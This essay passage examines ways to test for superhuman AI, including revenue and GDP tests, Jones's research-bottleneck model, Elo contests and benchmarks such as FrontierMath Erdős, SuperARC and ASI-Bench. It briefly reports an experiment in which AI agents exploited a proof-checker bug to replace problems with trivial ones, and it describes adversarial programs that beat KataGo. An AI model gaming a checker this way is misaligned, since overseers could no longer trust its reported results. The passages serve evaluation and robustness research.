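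| AI's work is better than | Against one professional | Against the best of 10 | Against the best of 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of professionals' work | 50% | 0.1% | close to 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | close to 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last two systems score almost the same in the ordinary test but very differently against the best of 100. That comparison would cost almost $8 million before grading, because it needs 100 deliverables for each of the 220 public GDPval tasks, and the professionals' time is worth about $361 per task at median wages. Graders would also have to find the best of each 100, and at their current level of agreement they would often pick the wrong one.

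A claim of superintelligence is tested more fairly by comparing the AI with a coordinated team that has more time than with the best of 100 individual architects. Such a team is also closer to the groups in Ngo's and Google DeepMind's definitions. A team that included an engineer, a lawyer and a builder might produce a plan that none of the 100 would have thought of. The tester could increase the team's size and deadline until it matched the AI, and report the size and deadline at which it did. This would suit open-ended projects such as designing a factory, but would waste money on the ledger.

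Grading the size of the AI's advantage would cost less. The Remote Labor Index already has a separate rating for work that exceeds the professional's, and its makers could publish how often evaluators give it. They could also ask the original professional how many more hours they would need to bring their own version up to the AI's standard. If no amount of time would be enough, the advantage would again be in quality rather than speed.

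These tests depend on people being able to recognise superior work. The AI judge overrated GPT-5.5 because it couldn't inspect the deliverables well enough, and a human expert could have the same problem judging the work of a machine more capable than they are. An engineer with an hour to judge an unfamiliar bridge design might reject it because they don't follow the reasoning, or praise it because they can't find the flaw.

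## Profit, revenue and economic growth

Financial tests of machine intelligence don't require an expert to judge the machine's work. A factory owner doesn't have to understand the reasoning behind a new process to see that it has cut costs, and customers judge carefully because they are spending their own money. These tests also have no maximum score. People have therefore proposed them at every scale, from the revenue of one online shop to the growth of the world economy.

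### One shop with $100,000

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed the smallest of these tests in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. An AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. As Fortune (2023) describes it, the AI must think of an original product, write a business plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. Suleyman calls this a modern Turing test. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* explains that he wants to detect "artificial capable intelligence", the ability to carry out complex tasks independently. He considers this a step towards AGI, so he does not claim that a machine that passes is superhuman.

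In 2023 he predicted that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years. In January 2026 he still described the test as the next big milestone to watch for and specified that the AI must make the money legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test, while a simple script that picks mutual funds could pass it if the investment had long enough to grow. At a return of 10% a year, $100,000 becomes $1 million in about 24 years, and at 7% in about 34 years. Requiring an original product rules out the script, but then someone has to check how the AI made the money as well as how much it made.

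Luck is harder to rule out. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million wins one time in ten. If a company gave $100,000 each to 1,000 agents and every agent placed such a bet, about 100 would pass, even though the group's expected profit would be zero. Launching a product isn't a fair bet, but results vary so much that one publicised success after many unreported failures would be weak evidence of ability.

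A better version of the test would give many AI agents and many experienced entrepreneurs the same sum of money and the same deadline. The tester would subtract the cost of computing and human help, and publish every final balance, including losses. The results would still depend on how many others were competing. An agent that finds a gap in the market can earn a good profit, but if ten thousand copies of it find the same gap, competition between them will eliminate that profit. The same model might therefore pass the test in the month before its release and fail it in the month after.

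### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets a much wider test, outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", but gives no procedure for checking it. "Most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid, and a system might pass by one measure and fail by another.

The value of work also changes once machines can do it. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and in rich countries machines have since taken over most of their tasks. Those tasks became cheap, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI could have a similar effect, although farm machinery was never autonomous. If a tester updated the list of valuable work every year, AI might take over one occupation after another without ever being able to do most of the work on the list. Fixing the list at, say, the jobs and wages of 2020 would prevent this.

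### A threshold of $100 billion

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more precise definition of AGI than the charter's, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the companies' undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

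That figure came from the investors' terms, not from an estimate of what an intelligent machine could earn. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a $92 billion return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the early investors had put in half as much on the same terms, a system would have needed only half the profit to count as AGI.

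The words "ability to generate" were also open to dispute, because OpenAI could have claimed that a system had this ability long before the money arrived. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one (Microsoft, 2025). A declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. The Decoder criticised the companies for not publishing a clear definition of AGI, the panel's criteria or the names of its members.

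OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. Under the new agreement, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). The agreement now uses a calendar date where earlier terms used a profit threshold and then a panel. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but both Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone. In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that give AGI less weight than the charter does, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

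### What else produces profit

An AI company's profit is roughly

profit = (price per task − cost per task) × number of tasks − fixed costs

The model's intelligence affects every term, but so do other things. Suppose a model uses $2 of computing to do a task for which customers would pay up to $10. If only one company has such a model and sells 10 billion tasks a year at $10, it earns $80 billion before fixed costs. If three rivals then release equally good models, competition may push the price down towards $2 and leave almost no profit, even though the first model works as well as before. Profit therefore depends heavily on a company's lead over its rivals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects such competition. In an interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella*, he argued that corporate customers will insist on several suppliers and that open-source models will prevent any one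 company from taking the whole market.

A mediocre system, such as a dependable program for filling in forms, might pass a profit test through scale alone. If a company makes a profit of 10 cents on each task, it needs a trillion tasks to earn $100 billion. That is 125 tasks for each of the world's 8 billion people, or about one a month for ten years.

Revenue is even easier to raise than profit, because a company can sell below cost as long as investors cover the losses. News reports usually give a run rate, which is revenue over a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI's run rate was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In mid-August 2026, The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put it above $40 billion, and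 on 29 September Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion. Revenue is unlikely to have risen by 75% in under seven weeks, so the two reports may use different dates or definitions. Anthropic's run rate was more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The latest figures for both companies come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about its own.

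If these figures are about right, customers pay a great deal for the models, which is better evidence of usefulness than a company's self-reported benchmark score. But the figures are poor evidence of how intelligent the models are. OpenAI's models improved between 2025 and September 2026, but the company also had more computing power to sell and more ways to sell it. Nadella pointed out that agents increase the use of computing because one person starts a program that starts many others. In the production function that Hanson recommended, revenue can grow because C, the computing power, increases while A stays the same. Walmart's yearly sales are roughly ten times OpenAI's reported run rate, and they come from the work of about two million people of ordinary ability.

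### Growth as the benchmark

In February 2025, Patel suggested to Nadella that Microsoft's AI revenue could grow from $13 billion a year to $130 billion in about four years, and asked whether that would require AGI. Nadella replied that he would look first for growth in GDP. He dismissed AI companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." He also mentioned lower figures, including 5% after inflation for the developed world.

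This test is on a far larger scale than any company's accounts. At Patel's round figure of $100 trillion for the world economy, 10% growth adds $10 trillion in a year. The reported revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic together equal about 0.14% of world output. Even that overstates their contribution to GDP, which excludes what companies buy from one another to make their products.

Some researchers set the threshold higher still. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson called growth explosive if world output rose by more than 30% a year. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth rates to 10 to 20 times their level before 1700. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year, so ten times that rate would also be about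 30%. At 3% the economy doubles in about 23 years, at 10% in about 7, and at 30% in less than 3.

A country can grow by 10% a year without AI. China did so, on average, for about three decades by building factories, moving people from farms to cities and adopting technology from abroad. The world as a whole can't import technology from elsewhere, so 10% growth worldwide would be much more surprising.

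### One fifth of the work

The limit on the speed-up of Anthropic's research applies to whole economies too, so a superhuman machine that did only part of the work might have little effect on growth. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If 80% of the work becomes 10 times as fast, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. If that 80% becomes 100 times as fast, output rises to 4.8 times, and if it becomes instantaneous, output rises to 5 times. These figures assume that people spend all the time they save on the other 20%. The gain will be smaller if they can't, for example because an engineer can't do a safety inspector's job.

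Because of this limit, total output measures machines' abilities well while they are below or near the human level, but hardly at all once they are far above it. Total output is only about 4% higher with a machine that does its share of the work a billion times as fast as people than with one that does it 100 times as fast.

### Jones's model of research

The fivefold limit assumes that no amount of extra output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, allows for some substitution between tasks in his model of how AI could speed up research. The model's three main quantities are the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest.

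In his main example, research progress is the harmonic mean of the output of all the tasks. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1, and the output of one rises without limit, the mean rises from 1 towards 2. The laboratory can raise that limit by moving some of its budget from the fast task to the slow one. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that took up 80% of the budget, progress could become 25 times as fast, compared with five times if every task were indispensable.

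For infinitely capable machines and a fixed budget, Jones's result in this example comes down to

largest speed-up = 1 ÷ (h × L)²

where h is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do, and L is the share of research spending that now goes to people, which he puts at about two-thirds.

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Largest speed-up in research |
|---:|---:|
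| 0% | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

In the first row, machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do but take over no new ones. Even this limit of 2.25 times is too high if "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, the limit is 1.44 times. Jones also considers machines that take over every human task but are no better at the new tasks than at their present ones. In his example, this also makes progress 2.25 times as fast.

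Machines cannot speed up research tenfold unless they take over roughly half of the research tasks humans do today, however intelligent the machines are. Beyond that point, machines that do 80% of these tasks and are 10 times as productive as today's machines speed up research about as much as machines that do 60% and are 100 times as productive. Someone who saw only the tenfold acceleration could not tell which kind of machine had caused it.

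These limits depend on how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones cites an earlier estimate for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median field matches the harmonic mean. But that estimate came from differences among the people on research teams, and AI may not fit the same pattern. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He expects AI to speed up research far more in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the time.

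Bottlenecks also appear in the wider economy. If software improves ten times as fast while housing and nursing hardly change, households will spend a growing share of their income on those two sectors, which will hold back average growth. Jones also expects more capable AI to have a larger effect at first than in the long run, because new ideas have become harder to find.

### The case for explosive growth

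Economists who take explosive growth seriously argue that the supply of workers limits growth now. When output rises, people can use the extra to build more factories, but not to produce more adult workers within a few years. If AI and robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear, because an economy could turn its output into more workers. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

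In the simplest version of such an economy, machines do everything and

growth rate = i × A − d

where i is the share of output that people reinvest in new machines, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and d is the share of the machines that wears out in a year. If A is 0.4, people reinvest half of all output and 5% of the machines wear out, the economy grows by 15% a year. If new ideas double A, it grows by 35%. The same machines would also do research, so better ideas would pay for more machines, and those would find more ideas.

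This argument does not require any machine to be more intelligent than a competent worker. A very large number of ordinary artificial workers with robot bodies could produce growth of 30% a year. They would then pass a growth test without any one of them being superhuman in quality, though as a group they might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Smith describes two more ways AI could raise productivity without surpassing people at reasoning. First, it could collect the small tricks that skilled workers know but have never written down. For example, the German company Zeiss is perhaps the only one that can make certain mirrors for chipmaking machines, and no single employee knows how the company does it. Sensors throughout a factory might let an AI learn such methods and improve on them. Second, AI could find regularities too complicated for a person to hold in mind,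 much as language models learned to write fluently although linguists never found simple laws for language.

### What a superintelligence would do to GDP

Jones and the advocates of explosive growth agree more than their forecasts suggest. His limit disappears as the share of work left to people approaches zero, so they differ mainly over how soon machines could take over the last and most difficult tasks. If machines soon did nearly everything, including physical work, the advocates would expect output to double every few years.

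Jones's figures suggest much slower growth if a superintelligence could do only the thinking. He says productivity growth of 1.8% a year has been enough to transform living standards since the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying that by his limit of 1.44 gives about 2.6%, so even an infinitely intelligent machine could fail Nadella's test by a wide margin. The first few years of such growth would look like an ordinary boom, but after 150 years people would be nearly 50 times as rich as today, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

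Others doubt that intelligence far above the human level would be very useful even without bottlenecks. Smith quotes François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance.

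Smith believes that machines smarter than people are "certainly here", while American productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. If he is right about the machines, the growth test has already given a false negative. A sceptic could reply that weak growth shows the machines aren't that smart. The growth figures aren't enough to settle the disagreement, because bottlenecks, diminishing returns and overrated machines would all produce the same modest numbers.

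### Late and missing benefits

Growth may also come years after the machine that causes it. Nadella expects slow change inside companies because they have to reorganise work around a new tool before they gain much from it. He recalls that before personal computers, multinational companies prepared forecasts by sending faxes and circulating memos. A fast computer did little to help such companies until they replaced the whole procedure. GDP two years after the arrival of a superintelligence might therefore mainly reflect how quickly managers change their habits.

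Some spending on AI appears in GDP before the AI has produced anything. Statisticians count a new data centre as investment in the year it is built, so a construction boom could raise growth even if the models inside turned out not to be useful.

GDP counts most goods and services at their market price, so it can also miss large benefits. If a lawyer charges $300 for a letter and an AI writes an equally good one for $1, the recorded value of each letter falls by $299. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but they can do so here only if they recognise that the two letters are the same service. The client can spend the $299 saved on something else, which will appear in GDP, but the lawyer may have less work. If the AI writes the letter for free, the benefit to the client may not appear in GDP at all.

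A cure for dementia might even reduce some parts of GDP, because families would buy less nursing care. The additional healthy years have no market price. Pure science also has little effect on GDP at first. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. The national accounts would show at most what someone paid for the computing, however great the intellectual achievement.

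### More code, few more releases

Within companies, researchers can see more directly where the gains from AI stop. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A bottleneck could explain these numbers. If developers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work of a release. That is plausible, because someone also has to decide what to build, test it and fix what customers complain about. But that speedup, a 180% increase, is the top of the range, so the true share may be different, and some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed. The downloads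 suggest that users' time is another bottleneck, since people don't have more hours to use software when developers write more of it. Trials that time individual developers can't detect either bottleneck.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found a similar gap across the economy. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

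The flat 37% is weaker evidence against AI than it appears. A company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of its profit to 10% would count the same in both years. Competition may also force companies to pass the benefit on to customers. If every bank halves the cost of answering customers' questions and then cuts its fees by the amount it saved, all of them have become more productive and none reports a higher profit. Agents that companies began using this year may also not have paid for themselves yet. Still, if AI had already made most large companies far more profitable, McKinsey would probably have seen the share rise.

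### Capable systems that earn nothing

All the financial tests can wrongly fail a capable system, because it can't earn money from work it isn't allowed to do. A developer may withhold a model because it is dangerous, sell only a restricted version, or keep its best model for its own research. The unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic had no paying customers, so ranking AI systems by revenue would have put them at the bottom.

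An AI might also have no interest in earning money, just as many gifted people choose work that pays badly. Suleyman's test avoids this problem by giving the AI a financial goal. But the company and GDP figures reflect only what systems happen to do, so a superintelligence that spent all its time on number theory would have no effect on them.

In the opposite case, a machine would be so useful that money lost its meaning, and the most capable system ever built would earn no revenue. Willison quotes a joke by the columnist Matt Levine, who imagined in 2023 that OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and sends them away. The superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs to buy anything from Microsoft, and capitalism ends.

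## Tests that reach past the best human answer

Unlike revenue figures, benchmarks rely on questions and answer keys that people write. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that benchmarks stop working once a system is better than the people who wrote the key. The tester marks the system's answer wrong if it is better than the one in the key, and when the key writers' own answer already earns full marks, a far better system gets the same score as a good human expert.

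His main example is chess. In 1970, when programs could win some tournaments but were no match for grandmasters, a tester could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves. The grades would have ranked programs correctly until the late 1990s, when they would have begun to mislead because grandmasters do not always prefer the winning move. Something similar happened in Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators and was highly effective. An answer key written by those commentators would probably have contained a different move.

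Medicine has the same problem but no final score to correct it. Suppose radiologists find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and their findings become the answer key. One program marks the same 50 scans and gets a perfect score. Another marks those 50 and ten more, from patients whose tumours no person can see yet, so the tester counts a sixth of its findings as false alarms. If doctors diagnose those ten patients a year later, someone could correct the score, but Manheim doubts anyone would check. Better treatments would be even harder to recognise, because doctors would refuse a prescription that looked harmful and never learn whether it worked.

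Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Above the human level, comparing a machine's work with human solutions becomes impossible or too slow, and nobody knows how to build a practical benchmark for *general* superhuman ability. They doubt we would recognise an ASI if we had one, and are sure we wouldn't if we gave it only mundane tasks. They suggest either automating test creation or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though successes on such goals are rare and feedback is slow.

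### Direct contests

In a game, nobody has to understand a program's moves, because the rules decide who won. Elo ratings turn the results into a scale. The stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

where D is the difference in ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 0.91, and an 800-point lead means 0.99. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets how much one game counts. If K is 10, beating an equal adds 5 points, while beating someone 400 points weaker adds less than 1.

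The rating scale can extend far above people as long as each program plays others near its own strength. In a 100-game match against a program rated 800 points higher, a person would expect to score one point. One extra draw would lower the estimated gap to about 730 points, and one fewer would raise it to about 920. Measuring the same gap in four steps of 200 points, where the stronger player scores about 76% at each step, is much more accurate. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on enthusiasts' lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The ratings come from separate groups of players, so the gap of about 700 points is approximate. Manheim notes that ranking programs against one another is also how we know that they didn't pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue.

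A game can limit how high its players' ratings go. A superintelligence could not earn a higher rating than a careful child at noughts and crosses, because they would draw every game. Strong chess programs also draw so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to find out which program is stronger.

A high rating can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far above the best professionals. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacking programs. The most successful attack lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong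 amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so each would need a higher rating than the next. KataGo's rating was an accurate average for its usual opponents, but none of them had searched for this weakness. A human professional who lost this way would probably watch for the trick in the next game, but KataGo's network doesn't change between games.

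Later defences helped only in part. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of the resulting programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against all three. This matters for using contests to certify an AI that defends computer networks, because its real opponents will study it for such weaknesses.

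Contests also require an opponent and a clear winner. Hacking and trading have both, though luck affects a trader's results, while designing a hospital has neither. A tester could ask people which of two hospital designs is better, as in some of the rankings of paid work, but the result would again depend on what people can recognise.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare against, so the tester needs another way to tell whether a solution is right. Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a network of points with an unusual property. The benchmark HorizonMath has 101 such problems, and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that this approach excludes most research mathematics, which asks for proofs of general statements. Even when a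 problem fits, the checking program may accept a formula because it matches the right value to many digits, which doesn't prove the formula is correct. The program also can't confirm that the required object doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems in Open Problems are unsolvable as posed.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark uses open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires formal proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he chose those that he found most interesting and that seemed most difficult, which gave 68 statements. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. A separate program, Comparator, confirms that the model has proved exactly the given statement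 and added no assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch also let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

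| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 attempts on the other problems. All the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. A company that announced only the five successes could have reported a cost of a few hundred dollars for most of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, makes a similar complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

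Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from OpenAI, which published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

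Checking all 722 manuscripts by hand would take roughly 1,400 to 2,200 reviews if each had two or three referees, as in the second round of First Proof, another test of AI mathematics. That round used thirty experts to referee 39 submissions. Many of the 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs, so referees would not have to check each step. To turn the total into a success rate, a tester would also need to know how many problems the model attempted and at what cost.

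A Lean proof can still prove something other than what the mathematician meant. An earlier system attempted formal versions of 353 Erdős problems and resolved nine statements, but these settled only four problems beyond dispute. One problem used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that when OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August, someone still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. None of the ten had been peer reviewed.

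A problem may also be listed as unsolved only because the person keeping the list doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had in fact found existing solutions in published papers, which was useful but did not extend mathematics. Bloom chose mostly problems that had received a lot of attention for his benchmark, though a small change to a known method may still solve some of them.

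The checking software also has to resist cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents proved conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Comparator blocks this particular trick by requiring the statement to be identical to a trusted copy.

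A capable system can fail because it has to write its proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the later formal version was 1.2 million lines of code. It was that long mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. A mathematician with the same idea would have had trouble formalising it for $300. The low scores on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore understate what the models can do in mathematics.

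A system that solves one open problem has added to mathematics, but this doesn't show that it is a better mathematician than people, who solve open problems every year. If one system solved most of Bloom's list within the fixed budget, that would be much stronger evidence, because no person or university department has done anything like it. But the list gets shorter as people and machines publish solutions. Only 51 problems remained at the end of October, and nobody knows how hard they are or whether all of them can be settled.

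### Credit for an enzyme

In laboratory science, an experiment can confirm that a discovery is real without showing who made it. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 23 September. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported an objection from a research group in Copenhagen, which said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

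Both accounts could be accurate. Claude may have contributed an important step, as Anthropic's word "helped" implies, after the researchers had done most of the work. Measuring Claude's intelligence from this case requires knowing how much it added to what the researchers gave it. That would take a complete record of their exchanges and a judgement, similar to one in a patent dispute, about whether the step was obvious from the material. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this difficulty by fixing the problems in advance and giving the models no human help. A laboratory could run a similar test by sealing its unpublished findings and giving a model only the published literature.

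### Compression without a human reference

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) want a test that doesn't depend on human answers. They treat compression and prediction as central to intelligence. For example, "write 01 five hundred times" is a short description of a thousand digits, and anyone who has found that rule can also continue the sequence. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. That length also supplies the weights in the Legg–Hutter formula. Since nobody can compute it in general, they estimate it by running a vast number of small programs and counting how often each short string appears. For longer strings, they split the string into pieces and combine the estimates.

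In the main test, a language model receives 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and must give a formula for each. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ ÷ 10 + δ₃ρ₃ ÷ 100

where ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gives a correct formula that is neither a copy nor a list of positions, ρ₂ is the share for which it only lists the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ is the share it merely copies. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the answers become simpler compared with the sequences.

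GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. Several older or smaller models scored 0.007 or 0.008 by copying every sequence. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored 0.000. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues list their own method, which combines symbolic and statistical techniques, at 1.000. They conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that further progress will require combining them with symbolic methods.

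King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) announced the team's work and included support from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, who said the work fitted what he had argued for years. Genewein and colleagues also see promise in tests whose difficulty comes from mathematics, because testers could keep making the tasks harder.

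However, the published scores don't support such strong conclusions. GPT-5.2 scored zero, although it can surely copy a short string of digits, which would have earned it about 0.008. The zero suggests that it tried to find real formulas and failed, or misunderstood the instructions, yet it ranks below models that didn't try to find any. GPT-4.5 led only because the scoring formula gives a list of positions ten times the weight of a copy. It listed positions for every sequence, and its δ₂ of 0.419 implies that, by the test's own estimate, these answers were typically about twice as complex as the sequences.

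The reference method gets a perfect score of 1.000 by design, because the test uses the same technique to estimate complexity, so the score is not an independent result. The method shares its row in the table with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that nobody can run. The language models did better on sequences of whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left these out of the main ranking because the models might have memorised them. This precaution is reasonable, but it may also have removed cases in which a model worked out the rule.

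The ranking includes no people, and the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well, so the test can't show whether a given score is superhuman. The researchers also accept that a system could excel at it without common sense or social intelligence.

### Research with less and less help

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 research projects that the testers already know how to do. The projects span 11 fields, from astronomy to robotics, and took more than 31,000 hours of human work to prepare. Each project is set at four levels of help, with progressively fewer instructions but the same data, required outputs and marking. The team tested 18 combinations of model and harness.

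| Level | What the agent receives | Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| B1 | the full method, step by step | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| B2 | only the general method | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| B3 | only the goal and the data | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| B4 | the goal, the data and irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 |

One project gives the agent recordings of a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface and asks it to predict a later state. At level B1, the agent gets the governing equation and detailed instructions for solving it numerically. At B2, it learns what kind of equation to expect and which numerical techniques are suitable. At B3, it must work out everything from the recordings. B4 adds misleading hunches about other equations and chatter about sport and meetings.

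Most of the drop in score comes between B1 and B2, when the agents lose the step-by-step instructions. Hiding the name of the method as well lowers scores by less than 3 more points on average, and the best configuration scores slightly higher without the name. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is turning a method into a working procedure. That is plausible, but the full instructions may also help agents match choices that the task's author made when producing the reference result. An agent that made different but equally sound choices could then lose marks at B2 and B3.

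Despite its name, ASI-Bench doesn't measure superintelligence. Every task must have a fixed result that a program can reproduce, so the highest possible score means matching the result the task's author already had. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how human scientists would score at B3. A good physicist with only the recordings and an hour might score 30 or 90, so it's unclear whether 51.60 is a weak result.

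The design could still measure ability beyond the human level if it used simulated data. A tester who generates recordings from a secret equation knows the answer even if no scientist could recover it. The tester could then make the equation more complicated until human experts failed, and keep going past that point. However, this would limit the test to problems for which people can create the answer first.

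Demis Hassabis has proposed a historical test, which Genewein and colleagues quote. It would give an AI only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s and check whether it arrives at general relativity. Nobody had the answer then, but we can check it now. The tester would have to keep every later idea out of the training data, and there may be too little earlier text to train a modern model well. Passing would show only that the system matched Einstein on one problem, and the test might mark a better theory wrong because it differed from general relativity.

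### Longer scales

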